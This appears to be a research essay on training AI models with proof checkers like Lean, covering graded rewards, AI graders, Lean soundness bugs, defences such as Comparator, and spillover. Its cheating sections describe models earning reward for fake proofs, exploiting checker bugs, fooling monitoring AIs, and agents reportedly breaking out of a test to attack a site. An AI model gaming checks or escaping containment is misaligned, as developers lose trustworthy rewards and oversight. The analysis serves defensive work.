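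A model may never complete a long program, just as it may never prove a hard theorem, and so never earn a reward. Developers can give partial credit to address this. Suppose a program needs five lemmas, and four attempts prove 0, 1, 1 and 2 of them. With pass-or-fail rewards, all four score zero and the model learns nothing. If each lemma is worth 0.2, the advantages are −1.41, 0, 0 and +1.41, so the model learns from the best attempt. But it may also learn to collect credit for easy lemmas and neglect the hard one that matters.

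*AIProver* (2026) uses graded rewards for a related task, translating mathematical research into Lean. Lean checks that the translation is well-formed and has no gaps, and a separate judge assesses whether it is faithful to the original.

*Lean4AgenticRL* (2026) applies the idea to AI agents more generally. The agent writes a plan and carries it out. A larger language model then translates the plan into formal language and divides the agent's actions into matching stages, so the training software can reward individual stages as well as the final result. This could extend Lean rewards well beyond mathematics, but the rewards will be unreliable if the larger model translates the plan badly.

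### The public tools behind the training

Companies that train models on proofs depend heavily on public tools. The most important is mathlib, which supplies both the definitions used in training statements and the theorems that the model can cite. Google DeepMind thanked the contributors to Lean and mathlib, "without whom AlphaProof wouldn't have been possible".

The library also affects what a model practises. Ren and colleagues left geometry, combinatorics and counting problems out of one of their test sets because these can be awkward to state in Lean. They had trained their model mainly on algebra and number theory, and it solved only 12 of the 77 combinatorics problems they tried from another collection. AlphaProof solved neither of the two combinatorics problems at the 2024 IMO. A donor who pays for better definitions in a neglected subject therefore makes it easier to train AI in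 that subject, whether or not the donor intended to.

Researchers share sets of statements too. DeepSeek added public collections to the problems it had translated itself, and used half of miniF2F for training and the other half for testing. Formal Conjectures, a newer public collection, contains research questions written in Lean. Moalla and colleagues ran h1 on 236 of its open problems, and h1 settled eight. It also found short disproofs of several statements, which revealed that they didn't mean what they should. One was a version of the Poincaré conjecture that lacked a necessary condition. The collection's maintainers have since fixed most of these errors.

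Finally, training needs many proofs checked quickly. If Lean took ten seconds for each proof, one round of DeepSeek's training would need almost 23 hours of checking. Running 1,000 checks at once would cut this to about a minute and a half. The fast outside kernels alone don't solve this problem, because Lean first has to turn the model's text into the proof terms they check. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* cites the Kimina Lean Server, a public tool for checking proofs in bulk.

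### Grading proofs in ordinary language

Developers can also skip Lean and train a model on proofs written in ordinary language. If a problem has a known numerical answer, software can check the model's answer against it, though a model can reach the right answer by bad reasoning. To reward the proof itself, developers in practice need another AI to grade it, because people can't read enough proofs.

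Models that write in ordinary language reached gold-medal scores at the 2025 IMO. An experimental OpenAI model solved five of the six problems within the contest's time limits, scoring 35 out of 42, and nobody had to translate the problems. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) points out that former medallists, not the IMO, graded its proofs. Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think got the same score with official certification.

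Formal proving did almost as well. *Seed-Prover* (2025) reports that ByteDance's system also solved five of the problems, although three of them needed the setting that uses the most compute. We can't tell from these medals which reward works best, because human experts graded the OpenAI and Google proofs and the scores don't show how the companies graded proofs in training.

The main risk with an AI grader is that it will reward mistakes. Suppose 5% of a model's attempts at a hard problem are correct, and the grader accepts 95% of correct proofs and 10% of wrong ones. Out of 1,000 attempts, it will accept about 48 correct proofs and 95 wrong ones, so two-thirds of the rewards will go to wrong proofs. Training will then make the model better at producing the kinds of mistakes the grader misses.

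A 10% error rate is realistic for models from 2025. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) tested how well models check proofs in a simple logical notation. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly judged 91% of its own proofs and 89% of those by OpenAI's o3, while o3 correctly judged 81% of its own and 92% of Gemini's. Newer models may do better, but proofs in ordinary language are probably harder to check, because they leave more unstated.

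Developers can give the grader detailed instructions. One prompt in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) asks it to confirm that a proof covers every case and that any induction has a valid starting point. Developers can also have the model grade each proof several times and accept the proof only if every verdict is favourable. This would prevent most false acceptances if the grader's errors were independent, but a persuasive mistake may fool the same model every time. The researchers also found that two open models agreed with themselves less and less often as the number of verdicts rose from one to seven, so this rule would also reject more correct proofs.

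Lean avoids nearly all of these errors, which matters most when correct proofs are rare. The exceptions are faults in the checking software, which a model may learn to exploit during training. But developers can only use problems that someone has stated in Lean, in subjects its libraries cover. A model that writes for an AI grader can work on anything people can describe, including subjects with no formal definitions, and its proofs are usually easier for people to read.

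Developers can now use both approaches together. In January 2026 GPT-5.2 Pro found proofs of several Erdős problems, and Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic, formalised them in Lean. The problems were fairly easy, and one had already appeared in a 2012 Chinese selection test. Checking the proof in Lean could not have revealed this.

*Seed-Prover 1.5* (2025) combines the two in training. It uses a rubric, a list of grading criteria, to reward a model that turns ordinary-language proofs into Lean outlines, and separately trains a prover to fill in the details. If the rubric rewards a bad outline, the model may learn to plan badly and waste computing time. But the error shouldn't produce a false theorem, because Lean still has to accept the finished proof.

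## Can an AI fool the proof checker?

People have already used AI to get false proofs past Lean, and at least one model learned to cheat while training on proofs. A soundness bug lets a checker accept a proof of something false. *The Equational Theories Project* (2025), which describes a large collaboration in Lean, calls such bugs "rare but not entirely non-existent". One bug can undermine every theorem, because anyone who can prove `False`, Lean's name for a statement that is never true, can then prove anything.

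### A false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

The Collatz conjecture says that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. Mathematicians have failed to prove the conjecture for nearly a century, but no test has found an exception.

On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean proof that the conjecture is false. The proof contained no `sorry`, and both Lean's official kernel and a week-old copy of nanoda, the main outside checker, accepted it. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, later wrote a postmortem, which skybrian quotes at length in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*.

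Kumar reportedly knew that the proof was false and was using it to publicise his new company, which relies on a different, formally verified proof checker. Both Claude and people who read the proof could see that it was a cheat. On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of `False` and reported the bug. Lean's developers posted a fix an hour later and released a corrected version the same day.

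The bug was in the code for inductive types, which are data types defined by listing the ways to build their values. An inductive type is "nested" if its definition puts the type inside another one, as when a family tree is defined as a person and a list of smaller family trees. The kernel handles a nested type by constructing an auxiliary type. If the original had a "phantom" parameter, meaning one that none of its data used, the auxiliary type left that parameter out, and the kernel never checked what the author had supplied for it. An invalid expression there could lead to a proof of `False`.

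An ordinary definition could not have triggered this bug, because the part of Lean that translates source code for the kernel would have rejected it. The proof used a metaprogram, which is code that runs while Lean processes a file, to send the definition straight to the kernel. De Moura describes the bug as an error in the kernel's code, not a flaw in Lean's logic.

Nanoda did check the position that the kernel skipped, but the old copy had an unrelated bug in how it handled projections, which extract one field from a record. Jeremy Chen had already reported that bug, and it was fixed a week before Gopinathan filed his report. Kumar's proof used the position that the official kernel skipped to hide an expression that the old nanoda would accept because of the bug.

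Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence, but he can't rule out that the AI had seen the report about nanoda. Joachim Breitner, who reviewed the fix, suggested that both bugs were found in the same month because AI models had recently become good enough to find them. Either explanation is a reason to update checkers quickly. A published bug report helps users who install the fix, but a model may be able to use it to attack those who haven't.

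This case was also easier to catch than many others would be. Most mathematicians expect the Collatz conjecture to be true, so a disproof was bound to look suspicious. A false proof of something experts already believe might raise much less suspicion.

### How many bugs are left?

Like Lean, other proof assistants have had soundness bugs. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* notes that people have found them in Isabelle and many other systems, and that another could turn up at any time.

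In a March 2026 experiment, Claude Opus 4.6, with tips from experts, searched for bugs that let a proof checker accept a false statement. It found seven proofs of `False` in Rocq and none in Lean's official kernel. This doesn't show that Lean is safer, because Rocq's kernel does more work, such as checking directly that recursive functions terminate, which Lean mostly leaves to software outside the kernel. The number of bugs a model finds also depends on how long it searches and how good the tips are.

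Lean's count soon rose above zero. On 22 July, according to the Lean (2026) release notes for version 4.32.1, its developers fixed a kernel bug that Patrick Hulin had found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. The Collatz bug followed six days later. Lean's developers then searched the kernel for similar problems. The Lean (2026) release notes for version 4.33.0, from 10 August, list twelve changes to the kernel and related checks. Five fix soundness bugs, including the two from July, and another fixes a possible one. Most of the rest make the kernel harder to fool but don't correct a known error.

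OpenAI then reported three more soundness problems, which were fixed in Lean 4.34.0. According to *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$* (2026), they were found by deliberately using AI to attack Lean, and an OpenAI agent turned one of them into two different proofs of `False`.

That makes at least eight soundness problems fixed in a few months. Most were probably there during the March experiment, so its result is weak evidence about how many Lean still has. Each fix makes the next bug harder to find, but Lean very likely has more.

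### What each defence covers

Lean's developers recommend a tool called Comparator for checking proofs whose author might be dishonest. It follows Jason Rute's idea of keeping the theorem in a separate, trusted file. Comparator processes the submitted proof in a sandbox, which restricts what the submission's code can do, and exports the result as plain text. It then checks that the exported theorem matches the trusted one, that the proof uses only axioms from a short list, and that a kernel accepts the proof. Lean's public leaderboard for AI-written proofs also uses Comparator.

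The export matters because a metaprogram can interfere with other software running alongside it. Hulin's bug worked only if a malicious metaprogram ran in the same process as the kernel, where it already had cruder ways to cheat. Comparator's users were safe from it because the exported text contains no runnable code. But an exported proof can still exploit a bug in the kernel that reads it, as the Collatz proof did. Two of the five soundness bugs in the August list, including the one the Collatz proof exploited, affected people who used Comparator without an outside checker.

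Some false proofs don't need a kernel bug. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) explains how the security company Trail of Bits used Lean in September to "prove" the theorem in a few lines. The company's researchers were testing a way to review code with GPT-5.6 when they found a function that gave two different answers. For a piece of text starting at an extremely distant position, the function's definition in Lean's logic gives an empty text, but the compiled version returned the whole text. Accepting both answers makes an empty text equal to a non-empty one, and any statement can be proved from that contradiction.

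The kernel never checked the compiled answer, because the proof used `native_decide`, a tactic that accepts the result of compiled code and records an extra axiom to show that it did so. Anyone who printed the theorem's axioms would have seen the extra axiom next to Lean's three standard ones. Lean's developers merged a fix for the most serious part of the problem about three hours after the report, and corrected the remaining mismatch five days later.

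The defences catch different tricks:

| Trick | Printing the axioms | Comparator with only the official kernel | Comparator with an up-to-date nanoda as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making a plus sign mean multiplication | Misses it | Catches it | Catches it |
| The short "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem | Reveals the extra axiom | Catches it | Catches it |
| The Collatz "disproof" | Misses it | Missed it until the July fix | Catches it |
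| A mistake in the trusted statement | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it |

An independent checker helps because a false proof has to get past every checker. Suppose each of three checkers has a 10% chance of containing a bug that an attacker can find and use. If the bugs are unrelated, the chance that all three checkers have one is 0.1%, and even then the attacker has to exploit all three bugs with a single proof.

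But checkers often borrow from one another, so they can share bugs. Lean4Lean, an outside checker written in Lean, had the same inductive-type bug as the official kernel because its author had copied the design of that part. Adding Lean4Lean would have given no extra protection for the Collatz proof. Someone choosing a second checker should ask who wrote it and what they copied, as well as how fast it runs.

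The Lean Kernel Arena helps to find disagreements between checkers. In late November 2026, its test suite included 97 invalid proofs. Of the 36 checkers entered, 15 rejected all of these proofs, including the official kernel, nanoda and Lean4Lean. Some of the 36 are variants of the same program, so fewer than 36 are independent. Attackers who want recognition can submit new tests, and writing the early tests exposed errors in both nanoda and Lean4Lean.

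A disagreement doesn't always mean a proof is false. Lean4Lean also rejected several valid proofs, including a very large one about the equations of fluid flow. People then have to find out which checker is wrong, but this is much better than accepting a false theorem without noticing.

The arena tests only how checkers handle exported proofs. When Rute suggested testing the wider set of tricks that Comparator has to stop, such as changing files on the computer, Breitner preferred to keep the arena as "a nice safe walled garden". A perfect score there does not show whether a sandbox is secure or whether a theorem means what its reader thinks.

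### Can people verify the checker?

Testing can't show that a kernel has no bugs, so some researchers are trying to prove kernels correct. Lean's built-in kernel has no such proof. In *Creator of Lean*, an interview with The Peterman Post, de Moura said he sees several separate kernels as the best protection.

*Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2026), the most established attempt to verify a Lean kernel, describes a complete checker that can process all of mathlib, a formal account of Lean's logic, and a proof that parts of the checker follow it. The work had already exposed one soundness bug. But the proof doesn't yet cover nested inductive types, which are complicated even in theory and are where the Collatz bug was.

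Checking a simpler logic makes the job easier. Kumar's company uses Candle, which he helped create, to check proofs in the logic of HOL Light. Candle has a machine-checked proof of correctness that extends to its machine code. HOL Light builds its data types from simpler definitions outside the kernel, so its kernel doesn't need complicated code for inductive types. But Candle can't read Lean proofs, and most of the mathematics that AI companies now use is in Lean.

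Breitner is working on a compromise that translates Lean's inductive types into simpler ones and then checks the translation. Con-leche, a newer checker written in Lean, goes further and comes with a proof that it can't accept invalid proofs. It accepted none of the 97 invalid proofs in the arena, although it declined to judge three.

A complete proof about a checker would still rest on one assumption. In 1931 Kurt Gödel showed that no consistent system capable of ordinary arithmetic can prove that it is consistent, i.e. that it never proves a contradiction. This applies to Lean's logic, so any proof that Lean's logic is consistent has to assume something that the logic itself can't prove.

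*Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$* shows that if Lean's logic is consistent, a proof in it that a program never breaks a certain rule must be right about the program as Lean describes it. Suppose the logic proves this, but the program breaks the rule at step 1,000. Someone could run the program for 1,000 steps and turn a record of those steps into a proof that the rule was broken. Lean's logic would then prove both claims, so it would be inconsistent.

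This is a small assumption. Mathematicians have used closely related logics for decades without finding a contradiction, whereas people found several bugs in Lean's code in one summer. Mistakes in the software or in the statement being proved are much more likely than a flaw in the logic.

### Learning to cheat in training

A bug in a checker is more dangerous when developers use the checker to train an AI. Kumar chose to attack Lean, but a model in training can learn to do so because it gets rewarded for it.

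Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a theorem that is too hard for it, and one attempt happens to exploit a bug. Lean accepts that attempt and rejects the rest. The method DeepSeek used gives the false proof an advantage of +2.65, the largest possible in a group of eight. The model becomes more likely to use the exploit again, including on theorems it could have proved without cheating. If the statement is false, perhaps because of a bad translation, an exploit is the only way to earn the reward.

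Something like this may already have happened with DeepSeek-Prover-V2. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) reports that at least three of the proofs claimed for the model relied on a bug in Lean versions before 4.20.0. The bug involved `apply?`, a command that searches for a useful theorem. If `apply?` doesn't finish a proof, Lean should mark the gap as it would a `sorry`. In some cases it didn't, and the incomplete proof passed. *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026) also describes this as the model exploiting a fault in Lean. The bug was in the software around Lean's kernel, not in the kernel itself.

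Three proofs barely change the model's scores, and they don't show that it learned the trick in training. DeepSeek had the model attempt each problem thousands of times and kept any attempt that passed, so the trick could appear among the successes even if the model produced it rarely and by accident.

The evidence is stronger for LongCat-Flash-Prover, a model from the Chinese company Meituan. During reinforcement learning, its developers found that it was getting rewards for fake proofs, according to *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026). They wrote a program to check the structure of each proof for known forms of cheating, then restarted training from step 80 with the repaired reward.

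On 1,024 training problems, the version trained on the faulty reward was good at writing proofs that passed the old checks but contained cheating. The version trained on the repaired reward cheated much less and produced a higher share of valid proofs. Chance is unlikely to explain the difference, because both versions came from the same model and differed mainly in what earned a reward. But the repair may not stop tricks that its designers didn't think of.

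Neither case involved a model learning to exploit a bug in the kernel, and there is no public evidence that any model has. Some people wonder whether OpenAI found some of the bugs it reported because its models were already using them in training. The published account attributes these discoveries to deliberate testing, and OpenAI hasn't said whether anything in training prompted the testing.

The larger worry is that training could favour proofs that fool both the kernel and the other AIs that companies use to watch for cheating. A model that became good at this might also be good at deceiving people, though this is uncertain. The LongCat model learned to write fake proofs, but that doesn't show that it would lie about anything else. Still, a developer who hopes to make AI trustworthy has a strong reason not to reward it for getting fake proofs accepted.

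*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* recommends that developers use up-to-date versions of Lean, check the axioms and apply the strictest available tests during training, not just in the final evaluation. Developers could also include statements they know to be false. These have no valid proof, so any reward for proving one would reveal a fault. Training a model to disprove statements as well as prove them can reveal faults in a similar way, because Lean should never accept both a proof and a disproof of the same statement.

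### A bet on the next false proof

In September 2026, two people bet $256 on whether an AI will fool the experts within a year. One is a formal-methods researcher with experience in cybersecurity, and the other writes and reviews Lean metaprograms at the Mathlib Initiative.

The researcher wins if someone publishes an AI-written Lean proof of a significant result that passes Comparator but turns out to be flawed. At least two experienced Lean programmers must have discussed the proof and taken at least 48 hours to discover the flaw. The flaw can be a bug in Lean or a subtle mistake in the statement. The money goes to the winner's charity.

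Both expect more soundness bugs and expect AI to exploit them. The researcher thinks experts will sometimes miss the exploits. AI companies have a lot of money at stake in training with proof checkers, and reinforcement learning regularly produces models that cheat. He expects the models' cheating to become subtler as they improve. He also argues that agents will misbehave under pressure from training, citing a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models.

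His experience in security has taught him not to rule anything out. In an attack called Rowhammer, a program repeatedly reads one part of a computer's memory until the electrical disturbance changes data in a neighbouring part. No proof about the program's code would reveal this. He can imagine an innocent-looking tactic that corrupts the kernel's memory in a similar way.

The Lean programmer thinks a false proof would be hard to hide from people who know what to look for. Lean lets them inspect a proof in many ways, and a trick that gets past the kernel will probably look strange in at least one of them. For example, if someone writes out the faulty Collatz definition as ordinary source code and gives it back to Lean, Lean reports an error before the definition reaches the kernel. A program could repeat this test for every definition in a proof. Code that interferes with Lean must also use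 certain distinctive commands, which reviewers can find with a text search.

Reviewers can do much of this safely, because Comparator's exported file can't run code on their computers. If they suspect a kernel bug, they can load the file into a fresh copy of Lean and examine it.

He is less confident about very long proofs. Experts can read a short proof closely, but an AI can write 100 million lines and hide a small exploit among them. Automated tests help because a computer can check any number of definitions, but they only find the kinds of strangeness that somebody thought to test for.

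He also admits that he has given less thought to mistakes in the statement, which seem more likely to lose him the bet. There is no equivalent of the Collatz test for a definition that is valid but means the wrong thing. Anders Hansen's team took far longer than 48 hours to notice the mismatch in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, though it wouldn't have counted for the bet because nobody found a flaw in the theorem itself.

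The Lean programmer also wins if an AI publishes a false proof and nobody discovers the flaw before the year is up, so the bet can't measure the outcome that ought to worry people most.

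## Does training on proofs make models more capable at other things?

Training on proofs may unintentionally teach a model useful skills, as well as ways to cheat. Capability spillover is a gain in a model's general ability from tools or training meant for another purpose. If proof checkers cause a lot of it, people who fund them to make AI safer are also making AI more powerful.

Training on proofs could make models more capable at other things in four ways. A model that learns to reason carefully in Lean might do so in other subjects too. Companies could add checked proofs to their general training data. They could also use Lean's results to train a grader for work written in ordinary language. And practice at writing verified programs might make a model better at ordinary programming, or at breaking into computers.

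Training on ordinary mathematics, with a reward for the right final answer, often improves a model's other abilities. This is better established than any similar effect from training on Lean proofs, and it doesn't imply that Lean training has the same effect. Even if it does, Lean training makes a company's models more capable than they would otherwise have been only if it helps more than the cheaper training it replaced.

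### What ordinary mathematics does

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested more than 20 open models that were good at mathematics, and found that most of them had not improved much at other things. To find out why, they trained one model, Qwen3-14B-Base, in different ways on the same maths problems. One version imitated worked solutions from a larger model. Another used reinforcement learning and got a reward for each correct answer. The scores are percentages:

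| Test | Before training | After imitating solutions | After rewards for right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition maths) | 13.0 | 52.0 | 55.7 |
| GPQA (hard science questions) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
| HaluEval (spotting made-up claims) | 35.7 | 2.3 | 40.7 |

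Reinforcement learning helped on every test in the table, while imitation seriously damaged some abilities that have little to do with mathematics. But the starting model had not yet learned to answer questions as a chatbot does, so some of the gains may come from learning to give answers in the expected form. Planning scores rose sharply after both kinds of training, which makes this explanation hard to rule out.

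Huan and colleagues also calculate a "transferability index", which divides a model's average relative gain on other tasks by its average relative gain in maths. The index can be very misleading. A third version of the model, which imitated shorter solutions, has an index of 741 for reasoning outside maths, even though it got worse at programming and medical questions. The index is so high because the model's planning score rose from 10.7% to 69.3%, which dominated the average, and because the index divides by a small gain in maths.

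Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Does Learning Mathematical Problem-Solving Generalize to Broader Reasoning?*, also found that the type of training matters. When they added short worked solutions to the conversations used to train Mistral-7B, it did worse on six of eight tests of general reasoning. But after Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct was trained on just 817 long solutions in which the author checks and corrects the work, it improved by about 10% on GPQA and 12% on LogiQA, a test of logic, relative to its earlier scores. The model also began to write longer answers in other subjects, and Zhou and colleagues think this is why it improved.

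If training on proofs mostly transfers a habit of thinking for longer, a company could teach that habit without Lean, using as few as 817 maths problems.

### What Lean training does

In the most direct test of Lean training, it made a model worse at ordinary maths. *Towards Solving More Challenging IMO Problems via Decoupled Reasoning and Proving* (Liang, Song and colleagues, 2025) compared ordinary solutions from a 7-billion-parameter version of Kimina-Prover, which writes Lean, with those from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, the general maths model it came from. The prover scored 78.7% on MATH, a collection of competition problems, down from the general model's 83.6%. On AIME 2024, the score fell from 16.7% to 11.0%.

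The AIME result is weak evidence, because the competition has only 30 problems and the drop is fewer than two of them. The fall on MATH is more convincing. Liang and colleagues blame pass-or-fail rewards, which they think lead a model to try one automatic tactic after another instead of developing a real idea. But this version of Kimina-Prover is "distilled", meaning it learned by imitating a larger prover. Imitation may have caused the declines, as it did in Huan's experiment with ordinary maths.

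Goedel-Prover-V2 lost almost all of its base model's ability to call other programs. Its developers started with Qwen3-32B and trained it on about 1.8 million formal examples. *Awakening the Sleeping Agent* (Chung, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that Qwen3-32B scored 89.4% on a test of calling other programs correctly, while the prover scored close to zero, even when told to use a tool.

Chung and colleagues then trained the prover on 100 examples of searching mathlib while writing a Lean proof. Its score on the general test rose to 83.8%, though none of the examples involved the kind of tools in that test. So the earlier training had suppressed the ability without erasing it. The model still ended up slightly below where it had started, so this isn't capability spillover. The tool-using parts of the examples also came from Qwen3-32B, the model the prover was built from, so the prover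 was relearning that model's habits.

Both provers had very specialised training, which the largest AI companies have no reason to copy. The general-purpose models that now solve nearly all of PutnamBench can still program and use tools, so a model can be good at Lean without losing its other skills. We can't tell whether Lean training made these models better at programming or using tools, because nobody outside the companies has seen versions of them trained without it.

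Some evidence suggests that Lean can help a model reason in ordinary language. *VeriLogic* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave models a set of facts and rules and asked whether a further claim was true, false or impossible to determine. Each model had to argue for and against the claim, with a Lean proof for each side. It was rewarded for the right final answer, and the result of Lean's check on each proof adjusted the reward for that part of the response. On six logic tests, this method beat the best competing one by an average of 1.8% for Qwen3-8B, 5.0% for Llama-3.1-8B and 6.4% for Qwen3-4B.

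That is encouraging for people who want models to reason more reliably, but the transfer is narrow because the tests are all about logic. The finished system can also use Lean while it answers, with up to three chances to repair a failed proof, so some of the gain may come from access to a proof checker.

*Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries* (2026) describes a similar attempt in logic training that failed. The model had to write a complete Lean proof after each piece of ordinary reasoning. On two sets of logic problems, it earned the reward for a proof only 14% and 4% of the time. The proofs that passed were usually a single automatic command that had little to do with the model's argument. The model gave fewer correct answers and reasoned less soundly than one rewarded only for its answers.

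The problem may be that writing Lean proofs and writing ordinary mathematics are quite different skills. *FormalMATH* (2025) tested models on writing Lean proofs, sometimes with an ordinary-language solution to guide them. The models did better when they reasoned step by step without one. The paper suggests this is because ordinary solutions leave out parameters and special cases that Lean's tactics need. The test concerns transfer from ordinary language to Lean, but the same mismatch could limit transfer in the other direction.

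Skills learned in one part of Lean carry over to others. After training on optimisation problems, *OptProver* (2026) solved 31 undergraduate problems in the ProofNet collection with one attempt at each, compared with 21 for the model it started from. It got no worse at miniF2F's school problems. These results are all within Lean, so they don't show that the training improves general AI capabilities.

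### Putting checked reasoning into general training

Companies can also translate formal reasoning into ordinary language before they train on it. *Enhancing Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs via Principled Synthetic Logic Corpus* (2024) reports substantial gains from training language models on artificial logic problems. However, Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues point out in *Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification* (2025) that the straightforward version of this training transferred poorly. Better results required putting the symbolic solutions into ordinary language and using a training method that limits forgetting.

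So the benefit may come from correct, varied reasoning, in which case the formal notation would be better removed before training. A program can also generate huge numbers of artificial logic problems without mathlib. Checked proofs of advanced mathematics might still be better training data than these problems, but testing that would require training one copy of a model on the proofs and another on an equal amount of the problems.

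### Graders trained with formal tools

The best evidence for spillover comes from models trained to grade reasoning. Kamoi and colleagues used Z3 and Isabelle to label 40,000 steps of formal reasoning as correct or incorrect, then trained two small models, which they call FoVer, to predict the labels. They tested the models on 12 sets of problems in ordinary language, where each model had to choose the best of seven attempted solutions to each problem.

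With a grader based on Llama 3.1 8B, the share of chosen solutions that were correct rose from 53.0% to 54.7% on maths problems, from 74.0% to 80.0% on three kinds of puzzle unlike anything in its training, and from 47.8% to 55.6% on questions about whether one sentence follows from another. The grader based on Qwen 2.5 7B gained much less, with its average rising one point on the puzzles and not changing on the sentence questions. Qwen 3 4B, a newer and stronger model, improved only from 86.5% to 87.2% on a selection of five tests. These results hint that formal labels help weak models most, though three models are too few to be sure.

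Kamoi and colleagues think formal training transfers better for graders than for models that write proofs, because a grader outputs "correct" or "incorrect" whether the reasoning is in Isabelle or English. They expect this to disturb the model's other behavior less than learning to write proofs would. But a grader trained this way can become too strict. One FoVer grader marked down a solution for rounding 5.444… to 5.44 in a step where the difference didn't matter.

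Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *LeanPRM*, compared formal labels with human ones. They had Claude write thousands of proofs in ordinary language, with a matching piece of Lean for every step. When Lean rejected a step, a model decided whether the mathematics was wrong or only the Lean. The team then trained graders on the ordinary-language proofs alone, without showing them any Lean. They gave other copies of the same model, Qwen3-4B, an equal number of training updates on human-labelled solutions or on solving ordinary maths problems:

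| What Qwen3-4B trained on | LeanPRM-Bench | Hard2Verify | ProcessBench | PRMBench | IMO-GradingBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 48.2 | 37.1 | 74.3 | 42.5 | 53.8 |
| Solving ordinary problems | 48.3 | 33.6 | 71.2 | 41.5 | 52.4 |
| Human labels | 60.3 | 63.1 | 83.0 | 43.3 | 57.0 |
| Lean labels | 74.7 | 72.8 | 74.9 | 47.4 | 66.4 |

Lean labels beat human labels on four of the five tests. The first test comes from the same process as the training data, so the other four are better evidence. Learning to solve problems raised a model's success rate at solving them from 30.0% to 47.5%, but didn't help it grade them.

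This is the closest anyone has come to showing that formal feedback works better than an alternative, but the comparison isn't quite fair. The human-labelled examples are mostly short solutions with a final answer, while the Lean-labelled ones are proofs, so a grader trained on the Lean-labelled examples gets more relevant practice. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues say they can't separate this from the effect of the labels, because they didn't have an AI label the same proofs without Lean. AI labels are also the alternative companies would be most likely to use.

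The Lean labels aren't perfect either. The team checked samples with Claude Opus 5, which found no error in 20 of 47 proofs that their process had marked wrong. They removed the most suspicious categories, but Claude still judged 13 of 30 rejected steps sound in each of the two largest remaining categories.

A better grader doesn't necessarily make a model more capable. When choosing among 16 attempts at an olympiad problem, the Lean-trained grader picked a correct proof 35.9% of the time, compared with 32.4% for a random choice. Neither team used its grader to reward another model in training, which is how a large spillover would happen. Claude Opus 5 scored 81.8% on IMO-GradingBench without this training, so a company that already has such a model would gain nothing by replacing it with the small grader. It might gain from training its best model the same way, but there's no public test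 of that.

### Programming and security

Training on verified code clearly makes models better at verified code. *ATLAS* (2025) reports that a small coding model, Qwen 2.5 Coder 7B, went from solving 15.8% of a set of Dafny problems to 65.8% after training on Dafny programs. In *Propose, Solve, Verify* (2025), a model trained on problems it made up, with the Rust verifier Verus checking its answers. It then solved 25% of a different set of problems with one attempt at each, compared with 11% for a model trained by a simpler method. Those problems also had to be solved in Verus, so neither experiment shows whether the models got better at writing Python.

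We shouldn't assume that training on proofs makes models more capable at other things. *AxDafny* (Breen, Letson and colleagues, 2026) found that a program's success with a verifier and its success on ordinary tests measure different things. Writing in a verified language can even lower test scores. *Dafny as Verification-Aware Intermediate Language for Code Generation* (2025) describes a system in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved Python problems by writing Dafny first. It passed the tests on 77% of the problems, compared with 86% when Claude wrote Python directly. It would pass about 88% if it switched to writing Python directly whenever the Dafny route failed to produce a program. This experiment involved no training, so it shows how useful Dafny is as a tool, not whether training on proofs improves other abilities.

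Transfer from general programming to verified programming is much easier to see. In early 2025, GitHub had more than 15 million repositories containing Python and only 409 containing Dafny. *A benchmark for vericoding* found that off-the-shelf models still became much better at Dafny over the following months. They can't have learned this mainly from Dafny code unless companies were secretly producing a lot of it. So when a company's best model is good at both proofs and programming, its skill at proofs may come from general ability.

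The most worrying possibility, that proof training makes models better at attacking software, has the least evidence. A model looking for the one input that breaks a theorem is doing something similar to an attacker, and models have found real bugs while working with Lean. Showing that proof training was responsible would require comparing those models with otherwise identical ones that hadn't had it. No such experiment seems to have been published.

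### What companies say about transfer

Axiom is betting that skill at formal mathematics will carry over to software. Ashvin Swaminathan told Mehta that mathematics is the right place to start, and called it "a transferable skill". The article gives no measurements of this transfer. The experiments above offer little support for the stronger claim that training on Lean makes a model better at other work.

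Swaminathan could be right in another sense. Axiom learned how to run many agents at once on a project with millions of connected parts, and its chief executive, Carina Hong, expects a lot of future AI work to be organised that way. Those methods could be useful for software even if no individual model became more capable. Testing a single model before and after training wouldn't detect this kind of spillover.

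### An experiment that would settle it

A company or a well-funded university group could measure the effect fairly directly. It would make several copies of a general model partway through training. One copy would continue training on the usual mixture of tasks. For the others, a tenth of that mixture would be replaced with Lean proofs, with ordinary maths problems that have checkable answers, or with the same proofs written in ordinary language and graded by an AI. All the copies would get the same amount of computing power, including any used to run Lean.

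The researchers would then test the copies on programming, science, tool use and computer security, without any proof assistant. If the Lean copy scored higher than the one trained on the usual mixture, that would be evidence of spillover. To show that formal proofs transfer better than cheaper data, it would also have to score higher than the copy trained on ordinary maths. Comparing it with the AI-graded copy would show whether the reliability of Lean's grading makes a difference. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) lists other factors that such comparisons must account for, including prompts, tools and whether the test problems had leaked into the training data.

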